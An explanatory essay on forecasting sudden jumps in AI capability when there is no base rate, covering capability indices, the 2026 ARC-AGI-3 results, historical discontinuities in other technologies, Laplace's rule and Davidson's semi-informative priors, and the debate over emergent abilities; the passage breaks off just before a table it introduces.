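# Forecasting Sudden Jumps in AI Capability Without a Base Rate

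## What counts as a sudden jump in AI capability, and why is there no base rate for it?

A capability jump is a gain in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that is much larger or faster than the earlier trend on the same measure implied. Governments and AI companies want to know how likely such jumps are because safeguards, laws and hiring plans take months or years to prepare, and most are based on the assumption that AI will improve next year at about last year's pace. An insurer can usually start from a base rate, such as the share of insured houses that burned last year. The jumps that worry people most, such as AI systems taking over AI research and multiplying its speed, have no base rate because none has happened. Smaller jumps have happened, but how many depends on what one measures and what one counts as a jump.

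### Two measures of progress

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and the scores no longer distinguish them. To measure progress over longer periods, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

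The stitching works through overlap. Where the same models have taken two benchmarks, Epoch can infer which one is harder, and a model earns a higher index score by doing well on the harder ones. For a model of capability C, on a benchmark of difficulty D and steepness a, the expected score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The score is 50% when C equals D. When *a* is large, a small gain in capability raises the benchmark score from near zero to near the maximum.

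The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch intends the scale to be linear, so that ten points mean as much at 140 as at 100. Scores shift a little whenever Epoch refits the index to new data, and developers can inflate a model's score by tuning it to popular benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. According to hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's documentation, in *Epoch AI*, the AECI draws mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

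The other common measure is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so Epoch AI uses their logarithm, which rises in a roughly straight line. On an ordinary scale, the last few doublings always look like a sudden surge. When the ECI came out, five points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

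### Steps, slopes and thresholds

People use the word "jump" for three different things, and a forecast of one is not a forecast of the others.

A level jump is a single step above the trend line, after which progress may continue at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies last substantially revised in 2020, measures such steps in years of progress at the previous rate. In its worked example, a quantity that was 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year jumps to 800 with a new development. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years to arrive, so the step is 95 years. AI Impacts counts only steps of more than ten years. That threshold suits bridges and cathedrals better than language models, which improve much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier, meaning the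 best ECI score of any model to date, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a ten-year step would be 140 points, about twice the gap between LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from February 2023, and Claude Fable 5, which held the record in June 2026.

Steps on the ECI have come only months ahead of trend. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), scored 6.6 points above the record Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set twelve weeks earlier. That gain came about seven months early if the trend is 8 points a year, and less than three months early if it is 15.

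Both of those trends are legitimate estimates, because progress was accelerating at the time. An acceleration is a lasting increase in the rate of progress, with or without a visible step. Epoch AI found that the pace of frontier improvement nearly doubled, from about 8 ECI points per year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

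Forecasters need later data to tell a step from a change of slope. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and reviewed results from unreleased models. They estimate that AECI scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to findings quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, grants that the public models alone could also be explained by a single step at Anthropic's Mythos model with the slope unchanged, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

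Smooth gains in skill can also have large effects when they cross a threshold. If a job has 100 steps and any error spoils the result, an AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 37% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete 90%. An employer might reasonably ignore the first agent and use the second, even though there was no jump in the underlying skill.

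A level jump brings a milestone forward by the same amount however far away it is, while a faster pace brings distant milestones forward by more. If a milestone is 42 ECI points ahead and the frontier gains 14 points a year, the trend reaches it in three years. A level jump of seven points would bring that date forward by six months, and would do the same for a milestone twice as far away. Doubling the pace would bring the first milestone forward by eighteen months and the more distant one by three years.

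Each kind of jump therefore needs a different forecasting question. For a level jump, forecasters can ask whether any model released in 2027 will score at least seven points above the line through earlier records, and one release can settle it. For an acceleration, they must compare slopes, for instance by asking whether the frontier will gain twice as many points in the next two years as in the last two, and they have to wait for those years' data to get the answer. For a threshold, they ask when a model will first do some named thing, so they need to know where the threshold lies as well as the trend. The threshold's location is often less clear than the trend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that topped the ECI. No one knows how many more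 points a model would need to meet that standard.

### One benchmark leapt while the index kept its pace

Events in 2026 show how much the choice of measure can affect whether progress counts as a sudden jump. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the foundation called the model "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

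On the ECI, progress over the same period looks steady. The frontier rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 167 with Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 of the preceding period. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but made significant gains on the firm's index for coding agents.

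These results can all be right. A score of 0.5% is odds of 1 to 199, and a score of 62.7% is odds of about 1.7 to 1, so the odds rose about 330-fold, or a little over eight doublings. At 16 points a year, the ECI frontier gained about eight points in those six months. If the odds on a benchmark double with every ECI point, steady growth on the index would therefore produce a jump of about this size. ARC Prize's observations suggest that its benchmark is similarly steep. The foundation scores models on how few actions they need compared with human players, and it had expected models to need far more even when they won. Results were closer to all or nothing, because once a frontier model grasps how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. None of this proves that the underlying ability grew smoothly. The ECI is too imprecise to rule out a modest jump, since Epoch's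 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than the gap between any two successive record-holders since GPT-5.

AI Impacts' method cannot settle the matter either, because it compares a new result with an established rate of progress, and ARC-AGI-3 had no history before March.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and manages its notes and memory. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how the press, including TNW, came to compare that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores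 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that the set-up alone can produce a large gain.

### The forecaster's vocabulary

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. If 20 of the last 50 new rocket designs failed on their maiden flight, the base rate of failure is 40%. Those 50 flights are the reference class, the past cases the forecaster chose as comparable. If the forecaster had chosen all rocket flights instead, the rate would be much lower. The forecaster can use the 40% as a prior for the next new design, which is the probability they assign before considering evidence specific to that design, such as its engine tests.

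A forecast of when an event will happen spreads probability over many years. Its median is the point with half the probability on either side, so a median of 2032 means even odds that the event comes by then. Its mode is the most likely year, which might be 2029 in the same forecast because many possible later years make the median later. Two people may therefore hold the same view even if one quotes the mode, 2029, and the other quotes the median, 2032. The tail is the far end of the spread, such as a 5% chance that the event comes within a year, and much of the concern about capability jumps is about tails. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 10% happens. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes.

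### Why nobody can simply count

There are few cases in AI from which to estimate a base rate. Epoch AI has extended the ECI back to December 2021 but advises caution with estimates from before 2023, so the reliable record covers about four years. It shows one clear acceleration, in 2024, and perhaps a second, at Anthropic since October 2025. A rate estimated from one or two events could be several times too high or too low.

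The measures keep changing. ARC-AGI-3 is the third benchmark in its series, and ARC Prize is already working on what should come next. Designers look for tasks that current models fail, and developers then work on those tasks, so a quick rise from near zero is normal for a successful benchmark. Counting each such rise as a jump would give a high base rate, but it would be a poor guide to AI as a whole. An index of many benchmarks helps, but it depends on having tests that still separate the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

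Even with better data, forecasters would disagree about the reference class. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AI belongs with most other technologies, in which many small inventions add up and a slightly worse version of any product nearly always comes first. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to start the field, compared AI with the evolution of human intelligence, in which he thought a small change in the brain produced a vast change in ability. Others point to nuclear weapons, which do nothing until every part is in place. Jumps are uncommon in Christiano's class and close to certain in the others, so a forecast depends mostly on which class the forecaster chooses. Even within an agreed class, the number of jumps can depend on the assumed trend. AI Impacts found eleven jumps of more than ten years of progress in the tonnage of Royal Navy battleships when it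 assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it fitted a hyperbolic curve to the same data.

AI development may also be changing as AI helps to build AI, and a base rate applies to the future only if the future resembles the period of the count. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80%, to the company's use of AI. If so, the years before 2025 are a poor sample of the years after 2026. The evidence is suggestive at best. METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times, and it allows that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most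 informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic also still use AI mainly as an assistant. Christiano thinks such help grows gradually, in which case old trends would become less useful for forecasting over time, not all at once.

### Rare, never observed, or not well defined

The phrase "no base rate" covers three situations. In the first, the event is rare, meaning that it has happened occasionally among cases we can count. Large steps in the history of technology are rare in this sense. AI Impacts has estimated how often they happen, but it looked where it suspected jumps, so it offers its frequencies only as a loose upper bound.

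An event counts as never observed if it has had chances to happen but hasn't. For example, the pace of the ECI frontier has never risen tenfold within a year. If the yearly chance of such a rise were 50%, four years would pass without one about 6% of the time; if it were 5%, about 81% of the time. The four years on record are therefore evidence against the 50% estimate, but they hardly help distinguish 5% from 1% or 0.1%, the range where much of the disagreement about extreme jumps lies.

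"A sudden jump in AI during 2026" is not a well-defined event, because forecasters could see the same results and still disagree about whether it had happened. There was a jump on ARC-AGI-3 but not on the ECI. The question needs to name the measure, the test conditions, the trend line, the margin and the date, since neither more history nor a better model of AI research would settle the disagreement. For an index like the ECI, it also has to name the edition, because Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical model in November 2026 and a refit can change the scores of models that nobody has retested.

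## What can stand in for a missing base rate?

Forecasters who cannot count past jumps in AI have two main substitutes. They can count jumps in other technologies and assume that AI resembles them, or they can assume some starting chance of a jump and lower it for each year that passes without one. The first method depends on which technologies the forecaster counts, and the second on the chance assumed at the start. (Some forecasters instead model how AI might automate AI research, which needs no count but a good many assumptions.)

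### Ten events worth more than a century each

Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports AI Impacts' study of jumps in 37 trends. The study measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events each put some measure more than a hundred years ahead of a clear earlier trend, and five more put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 events departed from a trend by at least ten years, but Grace did not find them remarkable because the earlier trends were so irregular. She used her own judgement to decide which trends were clear enough.

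Nuclear weapons are the most extreme modern case. Over about a thousand years, explosives became roughly four times as powerful for their weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, an advance that would have taken about 7,000 years at the old rate. Grace lists several features that may explain the jump: fission was a newly discovered source of energy, the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction can't sustain itself below a critical mass of material. But AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. Its evidence for that measure was weak.

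The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Aircraft had gained that speed gradually. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 flew at around 30 miles per hour, a speed the liners reached in about 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it could have made the crossing. But no aircraft could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919, and by then aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years, so the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped. The first intercontinental missile caused a similar jump in 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel very fast to cover the distance at all, so the first one able to cross the Atlantic was bound to beat the aircraft by a wide margin. Grace thinks anyone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

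Some jumps also began a period of faster progress. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists found the first in 1911, and the record temperature then rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year, while the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1987 a new compound superconducted at more than 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts estimates that the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, so in the terms used for AI, this was both a level jump and an acceleration. The printing press had a similar effect on the number of books produced in Western Europe, which doubled every 104 years before it and every 43 years after.

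AI Impacts found that its trends averaged about one clear jump of more than a century's progress per thousand years of record, or 0.1% a year. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. The two AI trends contained none, not even one of ten years. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of earlier entries, and no chess program between 1984 and 2018 was ten years ahead of its predecessors.

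The AI results are weaker evidence than they look, because ten years is a very long time in AI. Suppose that in about 2020, when the largest AI projects cost around $100 million, a government had revealed a secret project costing $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much. At the pace at which developers were then increasing their use of computing power, the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The history of technology therefore gives a rate for much larger jumps than most AI forecasters ask about, and almost no evidence about a jump of six or twelve months.

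*How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?*, a post on an online forum, estimates how many years of progress past AI breakthroughs were worth. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, made training 10 to 50 times as efficient. Efficiency had been growing about threefold a year, so that gain would normally take two to three and a half years. Better algorithms account for only about a third of progress in language models, so the post takes a third of this, or 9 to 15 months, which its author suspects is too low. The gain also took two years to show up in a large model. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was a jump of at least five years and perhaps decades, but only in its own field. The post guesses that a field AI researchers are trying to solve has less than a 5% chance per year of a breakthrough as large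 as AlphaFold. Two cases are too few to give a base rate, but they suggest that large jumps are easier to find in single fields than in AI as a whole.

### Choosing cases without looking for jumps

The figure of a third probably overstates how often trends jump, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group followed no formal procedure for choosing cases, and its collection is probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities. People suggested technologies that they thought had jumped, and the researchers looked briefly into each and collected data on the promising ones. A third of those promising candidates turned out to have jumped.

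Some of the jumps are also doubtful as evidence about technology. AI Impacts later noted that many records for ships and tall structures fell mainly because someone had the means and desire to build something big. One of the ten large jumps came from the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. About forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

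Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors, he reasoned, were probably not thinking about jumps. After reading about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the certain or possible jumps as big, including those in aviation, printing and radar. That gives a 24% chance that a technology has a big jump at some point in its history, well above the 5% that some participants in the debate had been using for a jump in AI.

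Sempere took several more steps to turn the 24% into a yearly rate. He guessed that a third of his 12 big jumps would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which leaves 4 in 50, and rounded the result up to 10%. Among the technologies that jumped, excluding printing, the first big jump came on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. He treated this as about 1% a year. A technology picked at random would then have a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, which happens to match AI Impacts' average. For AI, he raised the 10% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, which gives 0.6% a year. He did so partly because he thought GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, might already have been a jump. He did not call any of this principled, and said more thought might change the numbers substantially.

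Sempere's sample involves less selection than AI Impacts' but more personal judgement. For example, he listed the transistor as a possible big jump because of a design first made in 1959, but a critic pointed to data in which computing power per dollar grew at practically the same rate before and after that year.

A reply from AI Impacts supported part of Sempere's estimate. The group had investigated eight of his 50 technologies and confirmed large jumps in three, so his guess that a third would survive a closer look was about right. But the group suspected that 8% was still too high, because some of his entries were whole fields. "Robotics", unlike "condoms", covers hundreds of technologies, so it is likely to contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked this by dividing his list into broad and narrow entries, and found big jumps in 24% of each. Medium-sized jumps were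 more common in the broad entries, at 29% against 10%, so the objection may be partly right. It may also not matter much for AI, which is itself a broad field. However, most jumps within AI would be harmless. Few people would worry about a sudden gain in diagnosing cancer, for example, though many might worry about one in predicting geopolitics.

Another critic accepted the 24% but gave a much lower figure for the jump that people fear most, because it would have to come at about the time AI reaches human level, and a technology can jump at any point in its history. The critic also expected fewer easy gains in a field where many people had worked for sixty years, and noted that first versions often matter little. The Wright brothers' aircraft was a sudden advance, but for years it changed little that people cared about.

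### Is AI more likely to jump than other technologies?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) argues that forecasters should start from the low rate of discontinuous progress in technology generally and raise it only if they have a good reason to think AI is different. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The group reviewed the proposed reasons and found none convincing, although it calls the question open.

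One argument for expecting a sudden jump is that developers can copy a finished AI system onto many machines at once. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a week, but it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can enlarge the effects of a jump that has some other cause, but the group does not see how it could cause one. AI Impacts gives a similar reply to the idea that intelligence has a simple core that someone might discover in one step. People have discovered many simple things before, and large jumps have still been rare.

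A third argument is that AI that improves AI research would create a feedback loop, with each improvement making the next come sooner. In 2018 AI Impacts answered that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough to dominate, though it said it would reconsider given strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop. METR estimates that AI's help accounts for most of the doubled pace at Anthropic, which is evidence of a feedback loop. But an explosive acceleration would require the loop to keep getting stronger, and the estimate does not show that it will.

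The argument from evolution relies on how quickly, in evolutionary time, humans surpassed other apes at things like science. AI Impacts replies that evolution was selecting for short-term survival and social success, and that humans are not clearly so far ahead on those. It argues that an effort aimed directly at human abilities would probably produce a slightly worse version of them first. Yudkowsky's first reaction, in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, was that the absence of selection for science did not intuitively explain how quickly our ancestors became good at it. AI development does not clearly fit AI Impacts' reply either, because developers aim at useful abilities but also train models to predict text and then discover abilities nobody had targeted.

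AI Impacts' cases suggest a better objection. Aircraft and missiles improved gradually, but on steeper trends than the vehicles they overtook, and they took the record when their range passed a threshold. A new kind of AI system could likewise improve for years while it was too unreliable to sell, then quickly pass existing products. Slightly worse versions would exist, as AI Impacts expects, but they would be in laboratories, so people elsewhere would be no better prepared.

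The group also said in 2018 that it would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial jump on a measure people had already been working to improve. Biologists had worked on protein structure for decades, so AlphaFold's jump would qualify if the higher estimates of its size are right.

These arguments can go on indefinitely, because each side can name another technology that suits it. Richard Korzekwa, a director at AI Impacts, calls this "reference class tennis" and offers the first transatlantic telegraph cable as a reply for anyone who changes the measure mid-debate. The history still supports a low starting rate, somewhere between 0.1% and 1% a year, for jumps worth a century of progress. How much to raise it for AI, and how much further for smaller jumps, is a matter of judgement.

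### Laplace's rule

The second substitute doesn't require comparison with other technologies. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is how many times it has risen. The same reasoning works for an event that has never happened. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance p of a jump, and assumes that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

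The rule follows from a picture. Draw a line from 0 to 1 and drop a point on it at random to mark p. Each trial drops another point at random, and a jump occurs if the point lands to the left of p. After n trials without a jump, all n points lie to the right of p, so p is the leftmost of n + 1 points. Those points divide the line into n + 2 gaps. Before anyone looks at how wide the gaps are, the next point is equally likely to land in any of them, and only the leftmost gap means a jump. So:

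chance of a jump on the next trial = 1 / (n + 2)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the same result as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the share of successes as the probability. Without these imaginary trials, the forecaster would reach the absurd conclusion that anything that has not happened yet has a probability of zero.

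The rule gives poor answers when the record is short. AI became a research field in 1956, at a conference at Dartmouth College. As Epoch AI points out, someone applying the rule at the conference would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Few inventions of that importance arrive in the first year that anyone tries. Laplace's starting assumption ignores this, because it treats a 90% chance per year as no less likely than a 1% chance. After 65 years without AGI, the rule gives a more reasonable-sounding 1 in 67 chance for the following year, or about 1.5%.

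### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, in a report of 2021 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaced Laplace's opening 50% with a number that the forecaster chooses. Call it f, the chance of success on the first trial. A forecaster who starts from f = 1/100 reasons like someone who has already seen one success in 100 trials. After n failures the record is one success in 100 + n trials, and in general:

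chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (1/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case where f is 1/2. If f is 1/100, treated as one imaginary success in 100 trials, a hundred failures halve the estimate to 1/200. A forecaster who is more confident in f can treat it as ten successes in 1,000 trials, and then a hundred failures lower the estimate only to 1/110. Davidson mostly used a single imaginary success. He called the results semi-informative priors because they use a little evidence about research in general and none about how AI works.

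Most of that evidence is used to choose f, and it comes from history. Epoch AI lists the reference classes that Davidson used, which include about ten ambitious technologies that scientists have explicitly tried to build, past inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures with the time each took to resolve. The two substitutes therefore overlap, because choosing a sensible f requires a reference class even though Laplace's rule can be applied without one.

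Davidson also had to decide what counts as a trial. When he counted calendar years, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4%, with a range from 1.5% to 9%. The central figure rose to 8% when he counted each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial, and to 15% when he counted each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. He weighted the three equally and got about 8% overall. The formula gives the calendar-year figures of 1.5%, 4% and 9% if the first-year chances are about 1 in 1,000, 1 in 300 and 1 in 100. Epoch AI gives Davidson's best guess for the first trial as 4%, but that looks like a mistake, because a first-year chance of 4% would make AGI by 2036 about 15% likely.

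The model ignores how close current systems are to the goal, which most people would consider first. According to Epoch AI, Davidson saw this omission as a weakness that made the near-term forecasts too high, since AI systems at the time were far less capable than AGI. A forecaster who believes that AI is now close would object that it makes them too low. The model also assumes that the chance is the same in every trial. That is hard to accept for a jump whose main suspected cause, AI doing AI research, hardly existed until recently.

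### Three years without a jump

An example with small numbers shows which of these choices matter. Suppose forecasters have precisely defined a kind of jump, have seen none in their three years of data, and want to estimate the chance of one next year.

After three years without a jump, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 / (3 + 2), or 20%, that one will occur in the next year. If the forecasters count model releases instead, at eight a year, they have 24 trials without a jump and eight more to come. The chance that none of those eight brings a jump is 25/26 × 26/27 × ... × 32/33, which cancels to 25/33, so the chance of at least one jump is 8/33, or about 24%. Counting by the day gives just under 25%, and no finer count can give more than 25%.

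With f = 1/100 for the first year, the answer is 1/103, or just under 1%. It stays there if the forecasters count releases instead of years, as long as the chance they give each release still adds up to 1% for the first year. If they give each release a chance of 1/100, the answer rises to 6%, but then they have assumed a chance of more than 7% for the first year. Changing the prior therefore moved Laplace's answer much further (from 20% to 1%) than changing from years to releases did (from 20% to 24%).

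| Chance assumed for the first year (f) | Chance for next year, after three years without a jump | Chance within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 71% |
| 1/10 | 7.7% | 45% |
| 1/100 | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Three years without a jump are too few to correct a bad prior. They lower an initial 50% to 20%, but an initial 1% only to 0.97%, so forecasters who start with very different estimates will still disagree widely. Someone who began with Laplace's 50% would need 98 years without a jump to come down to 1%.

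The unit of counting matters when trials are becoming more frequent. If developers release 24 models next year instead of eight, the forecaster who started from 1% for the first year should now say 2.9%. This is why Davidson's figure was so much higher when he counted computing power, which was growing quickly. The count's start date can matter too. Someone who thinks that only the last year resembles the future has one trial instead of three, and Laplace's rule then gives 33%, although with f = 1/100 the answer is still about 1%.

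Forecasters can take f from the history of other technologies. After three years without a jump, Sempere's adjusted rate for AI falls from 0.6% a year to 0.59%, and AI Impacts' average stays at about 0.1%. Both rates are for jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress. Either would be far too low for a jump worth six months of progress on the ECI, since o1-mini was a step of roughly that size in 2024.

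### One number or a range

A forecaster who sees no good reason to prefer one row of the table could report the whole range, from 0.1% to 20%. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability, a set of probabilities consistent with the evidence rather than a single one.

The case against giving a single number is that it hides how little evidence supports it. An insurer's 1% may come from thousands of houses, while a forecaster's 1% after three years comes almost entirely from f, and a reader can't tell them apart from the number alone. Averaging the range does not help much, because the result depends on which average is used. The arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 20% is about 10%, the geometric mean is 1.4%, and three years without a jump give no reason to prefer either. The range above also reflects only the choice of f, not the chance that the model itself is wrong.

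A weakness of ranges is that they can be slow to change with new evidence. After fifty years without a jump, the top of this one would have fallen to about 2%, but the bottom would still be about 0.1%. If the forecaster also allows values of f arbitrarily close to zero, the bottom starts at practically zero, and no number of years without a jump can lower it.

The usual reply to those who want a range is that a decision needs a number anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss if a jump came next year. It is worth buying if the chance of a jump is above 2%. The range includes values on both sides of 2%, so it does not settle the question, but the company must still either buy the safeguard or go without. If it goes without, it has acted as though the chance were below 2%. If it adopts a rule, such as always preparing for the top of the range,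 it is using 20%.

Buying a bet only if it is worthwhile at every probability in the range can also mean missing a certain profit. One ticket might cost $4 and pay $100 if a jump comes next year, and another might cost $94 and pay $100 if none comes. The first is worth buying if the chance of a jump is above 4%, and the second if it is below 6%. Someone whose range runs from 0.1% to 20% cannot say that either is worth buying and may turn down both, although together they cost $98 and pay $100 whatever happens. Defenders of ranges answer that a sensible buyer would consider the tickets together. That works if both are on sale at the same time, but it helps less if the buyer refused the first before hearing of the second.

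Forecasters can give both a single probability to act on and the range of other defensible priors, for instance 1% with a range of 0.1% to 20%. A company that would act only if the probability were above 30% can then ignore the disagreement about priors. If its threshold were 2% instead, its decision would depend on which prior it accepted, and another year or two without a jump would not settle that.

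## Can measurements of AI systems show a jump coming?

A prior changes little from one year to the next, so forecasters also look for warning signs in the AI systems themselves. A language model's average prediction error falls so regularly that developers can forecast it before they train the model. Forecasting when a model will gain a particular skill is much harder. Researchers disagree about how often models really gain skills suddenly, but they have found a few methods that give some warning.

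### A smooth average and uneven skills

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss on each token in the text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.8 to about 17%. The average loss over a large body of text falls smoothly as developers use bigger models, more training text and more computing power.

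Individual skills often don't follow that curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores rose smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped, or were too noisy to show a trend. Small differences in set-up also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one research group's scores rose and fell as the loss improved, while another group's, with a different number of answer choices, followed a clean trend. The study used existing results, so the 39% may not hold for other tasks or for today's largest models.

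### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They compared models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple sums, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP, so the task alone did not determine the threshold.

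A long run of failures can also mislead people about the cause. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later beat chance without the design change they had proposed.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If errors are independent and only a perfect answer earns credit, then:

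accuracy ≈ p^L

As models grow, p rises gradually towards 1. For a long answer, p^L stays near zero for most of that rise and then climbs steeply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a jump by rescoring GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models got whole answers right more often than chance, though too rarely for a short test to show it. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

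Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss was already improving among models whose accuracy was still near chance. But they could not tell from the loss when accuracy would rise sharply. They also thought that a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because some of the jumps were on multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer and colleagues responded by scoring LaMDA on the probability it gave to the right option, and the jumps they examined disappeared.

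*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) does not claim that scoring explains every emergent ability, and later work found some that remain when the scoring changes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The task is purpose-built, so the result shows that real thresholds exist but not how common they are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

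### Fifty steps in a row

The same arithmetic applies when an AI agent does a long job in which any error spoils the result. If the job has 50 steps, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 0.9^50 of such jobs without error, or about 0.5%. If its reliability rises to 99% per step, it completes 0.99^50, or about 60%. The table shows what happens if the error rate halves every year.

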